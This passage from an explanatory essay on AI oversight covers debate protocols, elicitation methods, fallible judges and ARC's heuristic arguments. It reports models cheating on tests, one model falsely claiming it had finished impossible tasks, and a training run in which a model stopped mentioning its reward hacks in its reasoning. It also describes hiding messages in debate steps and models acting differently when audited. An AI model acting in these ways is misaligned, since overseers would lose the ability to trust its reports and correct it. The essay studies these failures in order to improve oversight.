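Alice has to find a sturdier argument instead. For a code change, she might provide many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion still holds if any one of them is in doubt. One such argument is enough, but for some true claims she may know only delicate ones, and the protocol then rejects those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with Lean proofs, which depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

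Under the 2025 definition of stability, a majority vote could shrink errors from one level to the next. Under the 2026 correction, voting cannot be guaranteed to do this, because the new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, rather than in its probability given the answers before it, and allows the errors to be related in any way. Suppose Alice cites eleven judgements, all correct, and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being wrong. He can add that whenever any are wrong, a random six of them are, which gives the majority a 1.8% chance of being wrong. So ρ is 11/6 for this vote, which is much better than the 11 for a conclusion that needs all eleven judgements, but ρ cannot be below 1 for any step whose result can change at all.

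### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language summary of the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed the title would change. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

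An overseer can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. In Barnes's view, the original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are also large and delicate, and the protocol doesn't do this for the examples she and Christiano gave. The protocol also gives little credit to arguments in which every step has to be correct. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had probably not seen them as only a completeness problem, and that the result should be significant for those people.

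Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment, and he and Brown-Cohen had written that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The remaining question is largely empirical. Barnes thought it was easy to find things an AI might know without having a stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it learned without example translations. But she thought such cases might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

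She also described a more ambitious goal, a protocol that recognizes when debaters would quickly find the flawed branch if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell that a proposed lemma is false before anyone tries to prove it. An overseer could trust a long, delicate argument from debaters with that ability, but prover-estimator debate has no way to take it into account.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist in matters of taste. In the proposed test, two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge does not see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for this would look like. Irving wanted more data sets that test for obfuscation, because most follow-up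 experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect it.

One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they share heuristics, for instance because they are copies of one model or Bob can see Alice's thoughts. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may recognize which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and the guarantee fails. This limits how far an overseer can rely on a weaker, trusted model as the estimator.

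Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving pointed out that she could otherwise rewrite any claim as polynomials over a finite field, as in classical interactive proofs. This would always produce plenty of supporting evidence, which would make the argument stable, but Alice would not know whether the evidence was correct.

Another reader asked about systematic human bias, such as a tendency to find gloomy claims improbable. Irving conceded that such a bias can make the conclusion wrong even if humans judge every branch of the argument, so exploring the branches faster does not remove it. At best, Bob learns to predict what the human judges will say. Irving thought this bias was a particular risk when AI systems do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

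### Experiments with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with the whole protocol. Both debaters were copies of Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the claims were possible answers to questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) replaced the human. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the correct labels for subclaims, which should be easier than learning from debate outcomes. They updated it five times for every update to the prover, so that it could approach a best response.

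Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, while the prover hardly changed from the original model and mostly earned negative rewards. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator assigned nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it was given the passage.

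Guan and Hou argue that this failure is structural, because a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training does not reach, but they do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. Their concern is reasonable given how the proof constructs Bob, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The models were tiny by 2026 standards and could not break down a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments.

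Experiments with ordinary debate suggest that the strength of the models matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. Debate did better in code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. These debates had no estimator, so they don't show whether a stronger model would learn to give calibrated probabilities.

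### Reaching the right verdict and still steering the judge

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, considers a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An AI can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only correct evidence, but choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge then correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

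The paper proves that this can happen in an earlier form of debate, in which one AI reports a probability at each step and the other can dispute it. Because estimates are never exact, the opponent has to tolerate small deviations. The first AI can therefore shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden message, with little effect on its chance of winning.

These shifts add up. Suppose a debate contains 10,000 independent steps with fifty-fifty answers, and the AI shifts the probabilities either all to 51% or all to 49%. No single step looks wrong, but anyone who counts the answers can tell with about 98% accuracy which way the AI shifted them.

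The opponent can also object to a steady drift over a window of recent rounds, which partly fixes the problem. A window of 100 rounds can reveal shifts about ten times smaller, but it gives the judge more work. Even smaller shifts can still go undetected, and shifts that vary in direction might too, since the method works against shifts in a constant direction.

The proof does not cover prover-estimator debate, but Alice has at least as much freedom there, since she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hiding information in subclaims as an unsolved problem. In the software review, an AI could prove that a change is safe by using only tests that make one supplier's library look good. The reviewers would be right to approve the change, but they might also choose that library for their next project, even though nobody has examined whether they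 should.

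## Whether training makes a heuristic more or less trustworthy

People trust an experienced engineer's sense of code largely because it comes from watching thousands of changes work or fail. A model's heuristics also come from experience, in the form of training data. An overseer who cannot check a heuristic step might still accept it if training tends to produce good heuristics. Barnes and Christiano turned to this idea because of obfuscated arguments. However, training may reinforce heuristics that score well for the wrong reasons.

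### Searching for knowledge that humans find plausible

Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the example of a model that names dog breeds. The developers have a set of labeled photos in which every husky is standing on snow, and they want labels for a second set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network may learn that a photo with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. A person would find this rule absurd, but it fits the first set as well as a description of the dog does, and nothing in ordinary training penalizes it.

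Christiano's proposal, "learning the prior", makes use of that human reaction. (A prior is a judgement of how plausible something is before seeing the data.) Barnes calls a simplified version imitative generalization. It searches for a text z that contains useful background knowledge, in this case instructions for recognizing each breed:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
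2. People assume that a candidate text is true and estimate how likely each label is for a given photo. A model learns to imitate these estimates too.
3. A search program looks for the text z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). P(z) is the plausibility of the text, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone using it would give to the known label y of photo x. The sum covers all the labeled photos.
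4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos, and a model trained on their answers labels the rest.

Suppose there are 100 labeled photos of huskies. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another gives the snow rule. Someone using either text would give each correct label a probability of 95%, which contributes 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1, to both scores. If people give the description a prior probability of one in 100 and the snow rule one in 100,000, adding the log of each prior brings the totals to about −9.7 and −16.6, so the description scores higher. People who follow it will also recognize a husky on grass.

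But the data can outweigh human judgement. If the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 97% and the description gave only 90%, the snow rule would win, scoring −14.6 against the description's −15.1. The formula counts each photo as separate evidence for the rule, although all 100 photos have the same flaw.

The method is attractive because the model never has to apply what it has learned to an unfamiliar kind of photo. In the last step, it trains on a random sample of the photos it will label, and people have already handled the change from snow to grass. In the software review, the first set could be old code changes whose security record is known, and the second could be new ones. The text might include a note that a certain framework checks a user's permissions before it passes on an uploaded file. An engineer who had never noticed this pattern could still judge whether it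 was plausible and use it.

Even if all this works, it only ensures good answers on average. In a discussion of the proposal, one reader imagined a model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions. If each of the model's answers has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that failures this rare would need a separate remedy.

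### Knowledge too large or too alien to judge

A text containing everything a large network has learned could be trillions of words long. Christiano hoped that amplification or debate would help people consult such a text without reading it. But people would then rely on debate to judge whether its claims were plausible, and a dishonest debater could again hide a flaw where nobody could find it.

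Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who labels photos from written instructions and has to go through each image pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". If the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active, the blind person could conclude that the photo probably shows a husky.

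The notes can be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector as a husky detector, the network predicts the training labels just as well. A person has to notice that the detector responds to snow and not to the ears, tail or coat. That is feasible for dogs, but Barnes was much less sure how anybody could do it for protein folding. Christiano later came to think z would have to look much like the weights of a neural network to compete with ordinary training, and that this seemed really hard.

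Another objection is that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements, and nobody knows how to do it for thousands of claims that affect one another. A partial answer is that people only have to judge whether a given change makes z more or less plausible.

The simpler plan of rewarding a model for correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious would not ensure that the explanations match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalization, an explanation z scores well only if people can use it to predict the data themselves. Barnes described the method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and developers still have no practical way to find or judge such a z for a large model.

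Without such a method, developers have to train on questions people can check and hope that the model answers the rest truthfully. It might not, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, because a model could learn to give whichever answers would look best to its overseers instead of accurate ones. The two policies differ only on questions whose answers the overseers cannot check, and the policy of looking good may be simpler to learn.

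### Students that outperform their teachers

One way to test this is to have a weak model stand in for the human overseer. In what OpenAI called weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels some examples and a stronger model trains on those labels. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, the strong models consistently did better than their teachers. They would have done no better if they had learned only to reproduce their teachers' answers, including the mistakes.

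Researchers measure success by how much of the performance gap the student recovers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.5 means the student is right 70% of the time.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to raise this score, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student and a half-billion-parameter one as the teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97 on a dataset of chats, at a cost of about $18,000.

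The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Claude's impressive gain vanished in production. The agents could also submit their ideas to an evaluation server, which an overseer who does not know the right answers would not have. Such an overseer cannot tell which of many training methods has worked.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models without a teacher. They had the models label examples and then trained them on their own labels. Their algorithm looks for labels that fit together, scoring a set of labels by adding up how confidently the model can predict each one from all the others and subtracting a penalty for contradictions.

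In one of their examples, the model has to label four statements about harmlessness as true or false. Two compare lying with honesty, in opposite orders, and two compare hacking a program's tests with writing correct code, so one statement in each pair must be true and the other false. Labeling both honesty and correct code as more harmless gets a high score, because the model has already learned a concept of harmlessness that makes each judgment easier to predict from the other. Without the penalty for contradictions, the algorithm sometimes gives every example the same label.

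Models trained on these labels were right 90.9% of the time on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct answers. When they checked solutions to math problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. They were slightly better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (68.0% against 65.5%).

The test most relevant to oversight asked which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman, a task people do badly. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels reached about 80%, as did one trained on the correct answers. So a model can generalize truthfully on at least some questions that its supervisors cannot answer reliably.

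Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model, a model trained to score replies, built from 5,000 comparisons that the model had labeled itself. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. However, another reward model gave these scores, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests with known answers.

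*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Many different rules can fit a small set of correct labels, and preferring answers that are coherent under the pretrained model helps to choose among them. The pretrained model is a good guide because it was trained on more data than anything else available. Using its prior to correct for the limits of human labels reverses Christiano's approach, which uses human judgement to correct the network's prior.

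### Tests designed to make elicitation fail

The approach works only if the concept the overseer wants stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their algorithm did no better than random guessing because the model had no information about this preference.

A more worrying case arises when something else stands out more than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use either no labels or labels for much easier questions. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

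Another test used political statements that had been rated for accuracy. The methods were supposed to label which statements were factually correct, but almost all of them produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. These labels could be consistent with one another, so checking for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

In another test, which resembles the software review, the methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. At least 99% of the training examples were safe, as real examples usually are. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. Only one method exceeded 75%. It had learned from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 87% with a large model but 67% with a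 smaller one.

The methods were also overconfident about questions that have no correct answer, scoring political value judgements about as extremely as right and wrong math solutions. An overseer would therefore lose a useful warning sign, because decisions such as whether a risk is worth taking would look as certain as arithmetic.

These experiments used Llama models from 2024, which answered without reasoning step by step. The experiments also left out the algorithm that Wen and colleagues used, although they included one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Newer models may well do better. But Canavan and colleagues could detect the failures only because they had the correct answers. People who need elicitation without labels don't have those answers, so they would not notice the same failures.

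### A judge that is wrong once in 1,000 times

A model can learn the wrong rule by accident. Training it against a judge adds another danger, because the training searches for answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts one bad answer in 1,000. If it sees 1,000 bad answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 bad answers, the chance is over 99%. An audit of random answers would find the same low error rate in either case.

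Suppose an AI keeps submitting answers until the judge accepts one. Only one attempt in 1,000 is good, and the judge accepts every good answer but also one in 1,000 bad ones. Out of a million attempts, it accepts 1,000 good answers and 999 bad ones. An accepted answer is about as likely to be bad as good, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time. The same effect appeared when a Google DeepMind system attempted 700 Erdős problems. Most of the answers that experts graded were fundamentally flawed, although an AI verifier had passed them. A second, equally accurate judge with independent errors would reduce the 999 bad answers to about one, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

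Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common, including those that succeed by fooling the judge. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain kind of task, but one in 1,000 of its answers happens to include a phrase that makes the judge accept it. If each round of training doubles the odds of such an answer, about half of all answers will include the phrase after ten rounds. The same judge will then accept about half of the model's bad answers, up from one in 1,000.

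Training can also improve a model's answers while making its remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose 5% of its answers contain an obvious mistake, which reviewers always catch, and another 1% contain a subtle one, which they never catch. If training removes everything the reviewers catch, the error rate falls from 6% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from five sixths to zero. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors in AI-generated safety research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

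There is evidence that such training goes wrong with both human and AI judges. Canavan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. In math experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that training with an AI judge, even with a debate opponent, reached a lower peak accuracy than training on the true answers.

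Models also cheat on automatic tests, which can be exploited in much the same way as learned judges. Bowkis and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.7 was given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Both figures come from the models' own developers, and newer models have since replaced these two. A person can still catch this kind of cheating fairly easily by reading the code and seeing that it does not do the job, but an overseer cannot check an AI's judgement about risk that way.

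### Training on written reasoning

Models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut. In October 2026 Google reported on a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Yet features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

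Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. If the features of the solutions are a good measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

This was one small training run outside any production model. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and there the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the first run.

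The result matters for heuristic steps because written reasoning is one of the few signs of whether an AI has used a heuristic faithfully. In the software review, the AI might write that some code looks unsafe and then approve it anyway. An overseer who reads this can discard the approval. But if developers penalize the model for writing such doubts, it may learn to approve the code without mentioning them.

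### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

Human judges also make systematic mistakes, and training can lead debaters to the questions that judges get wrong. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate some of these mistakes even if nobody knows where they are. The overseer assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, then tests whether errors within that limit could reverse the conclusion. If they could, the overseer treats the answer as uncertain.

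To carry out the test, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds under every such set of changes.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 1,000 answers are yes, and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. If 700 are yes, 690 remain and Alice wins. If only 505 are yes, Bob can reduce them to 495, so the overseer should report that the result is too close to call. In the software review, where all 1,000 judgements have to hold, Bob can defeat the claim by changing just one.

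Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob after he has seen the main question, then asking the snapshot whether it rejects a particular human answer. The overseer restores the snapshot after each question, as in the rewinding protocol. The overseer can also ask about a random sample of answers to check that the snapshot does not reject too many of them.

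Spot checks need the same kind of robustness, but to protect against a prover who misreports answers. An overseer who faces both human error and misreporting has to divide the margin between them. A vote of 700 to 300 survives changes to 19.9% of the answers. If people may be wrong about 5%, the spot checks have to rule out misreporting of more than 14.9%, which takes 19 random checks instead of 14 for 95% confidence.

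The proposal depends on what ε is a fraction of. Suppose it is a fraction of all the answers that engineers normally give about code, say ten million a year. It may be reasonable to assume that 99% of these are right, but Bob can then change 100,000 answers, including every one in the review, so Alice could never establish anything. A reader raised this objection using the question of whether one particular program ever stops running. The answers relevant to that question are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can change every relevant one.

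ε could instead refer to the questions that come up in this debate. Bob can then change only ten answers out of 1,000, and Alice has a chance. But the overseer has to assume that people are right 99% of the time on questions that trained debaters have led them to. Irving warned that these may be strange questions, for which people's normal accuracy is little evidence of how often they are right. The overseer therefore needs an assumption that is hard to justify, because the one that is easy to believe is too weak to be useful.

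Another reader asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare against. One suggestion was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often their answers differ from the usual ones. This would reveal mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but not those the experts also make. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The protocol would then be as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but that may not be cautious enough.

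With realistic computing power, Bob can consider only sets of errors that have a reasonably short description. "People are too optimistic about new safety techniques" is short enough, so the method might handle this kind of bias well, provided Bob thinks of it and it affects few enough questions.

In the software review, the engineers might misunderstand how one new framework handles uploaded files. Less than 1% of the questions they normally answer might involve that framework, so most reviews would be unaffected. But an AI trained to win their approval would learn to base its arguments on that framework whenever it could.

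## Heuristic arguments that a machine can check

Most of the checks so far depend on what a model writes, so a model that has learned to write what its judges want to read can pass them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano leads, wants to reason from a model's weights instead, using arguments that are weaker than proofs but precise enough for a program to evaluate. No person would have to follow these arguments, just as no person has to follow a long formal proof that a trusted kernel has accepted. ARC has worked out much of what such a program should do and has had some success with very simple networks, but it does not yet have a program that works in general.

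### Assuming that two things are unrelated

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians guess at things they cannot prove. Suppose we want the average value of a product XY and know nothing about how X and Y are related. The natural guess is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the expected value, or average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. We keep this guess until someone gives an argument that X and Y are related. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence.

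Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Proving how many there are is very hard, but estimating the number is easy. A number x close to t is prime with probability about 1/ln t. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln t)². Adding this up over the numbers below one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

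The two events are related, however, because x and x + 2 are both odd or both even. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but only 1/3 for x and x + 2. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes get steadily smaller. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 8,250 pairs. The true count is 8,169. If pairs turned up at random at the predicted rate, a difference of about 90 would be typical, so the gap of about 80 does not suggest that anything is missing from the estimate.

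The same reasoning can also fail completely. It predicts thousands of pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Other connections are much harder to notice. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence gives a 100% chance of a solution in positive whole numbers. There is none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small ones to start from. A probability from this kind of argument therefore accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that somebody will find a connection that changes the estimate.

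### An estimator in place of a verifier

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). It does not look for arguments itself. If it receives none, it returns a default guess, whereas a proof verifier cannot assess whether a statement is true until it receives a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each of the twenty digits is 4.5, so the default estimate is 90. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

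Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimates add up, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
3. Once it has received a proof that X is at least zero, its estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
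5. Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change them either.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

Simple rules easily violate these properties. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values still possible given the arguments. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product at ½, so its estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

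### Cumulant propagation

Their best candidate estimates the average result of a calculation made of additions and multiplications when the inputs are random. The crudest version tracks the average of each intermediate value. This is exact for sums, but for products it relies on the presumption of independence and multiplies the factors' averages. If z is a random input with average 0 and variance 1, the method estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

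We can correct this by also tracking covariances, because E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). Three-way and higher relationships need further terms. Averages, covariances and these further terms are all cumulants. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), every cumulant beyond the second is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation computes the cumulants at each step from those at earlier steps and treats any it does not track as zero.

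Tracking every cumulant soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 intermediate values form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. An argument in this system is therefore a list of the few cumulants worth tracking. Someone who understands the calculation can choose them, and the program does the arithmetic.

However, leaving some out can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the program uses zero. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. X and Z both closely follow Y, so we should expect them to follow each other. A guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for their covariance would give a sensible estimate of 0.42.

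Christiano and colleagues can make this kind of repair for covariances, but they know of no repair for higher cumulants that avoids exponential computation. Replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero would discard information the program had gathered, and the estimates for the parts of a sum would no longer add up to the estimate for the whole.

### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

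The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for another property that might narrow the search, and described the results in a 2024 paper. Under what ARC calls the principle of unpredictable errors, an estimator that can predict that its guesses will be too low should already have raised them.

One way to state it resembles the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) should equal G(Y | Π′). In the square root example, the estimator's estimate of the total is 90.5 when it is given the first digit. Given only that digit, it should also output 90.5 as its prediction of what its estimate will be once it has the second digit. But an estimator could satisfy this equation by detecting queries about its own estimates and handling them as a special case. The equation also gives little guidance on how to estimate anything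 else.

ARC therefore tried a more objective version, called accuracy. For quantities Y drawn from some distribution, each with a clue X, the estimator is accurate with respect to X if its errors are uncorrelated with X, or in symbols, E[(Y − G(Y | Π))X] = 0. For example, if Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with average 0, the estimate 3b has the right average, but its error is 2a, which is perfectly correlated with a. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the error.

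Linear regression finds such corrections automatically by giving each clue the right weight. But the weights can be hard to calculate, even approximately. ARC found a simple family of problems in which an efficient way to calculate the weights would also give an efficient way to solve 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

Judging estimators by accuracy can also lead to choosing the wrong one. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Computing the permanent is intractable for large tables, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates: 10.5 from the row totals, 12 from the column totals, and 12.5 from the total of all the entries. A natural way to combine them is 10.5 × 12/12.5 = 10.08, which is very close to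 the true value. Yet this formula is not accurate, in ARC's sense, for any natural distribution of tables. The regression formula is accurate, but it can give a negative estimate for a table with no negative entries. ARC rejected accuracy for these reasons and left open how to state the principle correctly.

### Surprise accounting and the no-coincidence conjecture

A correct proof can fail to explain why its conclusion is true. Suppose a circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 for all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would have probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1,024 bits of surprise. Running the circuit on every input proves that the output is always 1, but each of the 1,024 results still seems like luck. The result stops being surprising once we learn that the last gate computes "v or not v" for some value v, and this explanation might take only 20 bits to write down.

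Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. In this example, having no explanation scores −1,024 bits, and so does the exhaustive proof if each of its steps counts as one bit. The short explanation scores −20. They consider the formula too crude, since length is only a rough measure of how surprising an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this method surprise accounting. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the same thinking to neural networks. Proofs about networks are hard largely because they have to rule out hidden structure, whereas in a heuristic explanation we assume there is none until somebody points it out.

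The approach works only if surprising facts usually have short explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has called a belief of this kind the no-coincidence principle. In 2025 Eric Neyman turned it into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

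For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,000 that do. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property, that none do, for a simple reason, such as always flipping the last bit. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that a program can recognize. More precisely, it is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, accepts every circuit with the property when given some advice of polynomial length, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

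V only has to tell circuits with the property apart from nearly all random ones, not prove that they have it, so the conjecture is easier to believe than the claim that every such circuit has a short proof. ARC first considered a simpler version about triangles in random networks, but it turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. One reader doubted that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments was enough to save the conjecture, because some things may be true without any simpler explanation.

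Nobody seems to have published a proof of the conjecture. An unconditional refutation would also prove that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, V could determine whether a circuit has the property without any advice. That question is still open, so a refutation today has to rely on an unproven assumption. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with one plausible assumption, implies much stronger versions.

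### Estimating what a network does without running it

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can, as Eric Neyman explains in *ARC progress update* (2025). The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the claim that reasoning about the weights can always do at least as well, on average over random networks, for the same amount of computation.

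The reasoning has to be "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that it has no clear definition of this word, but explains it roughly as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Suppose we score each number below 2³⁰ (about a billion) as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. We check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero and adds only the scores it has checked, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It would count the unchecked numbers as anything other than zero only if it had an argument for why +1 is more common.

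Audits extrapolate in the way this rule forbids. That is reasonable when the cases in use resemble the audited cases, but a model that can recognize an audit may behave differently during one.

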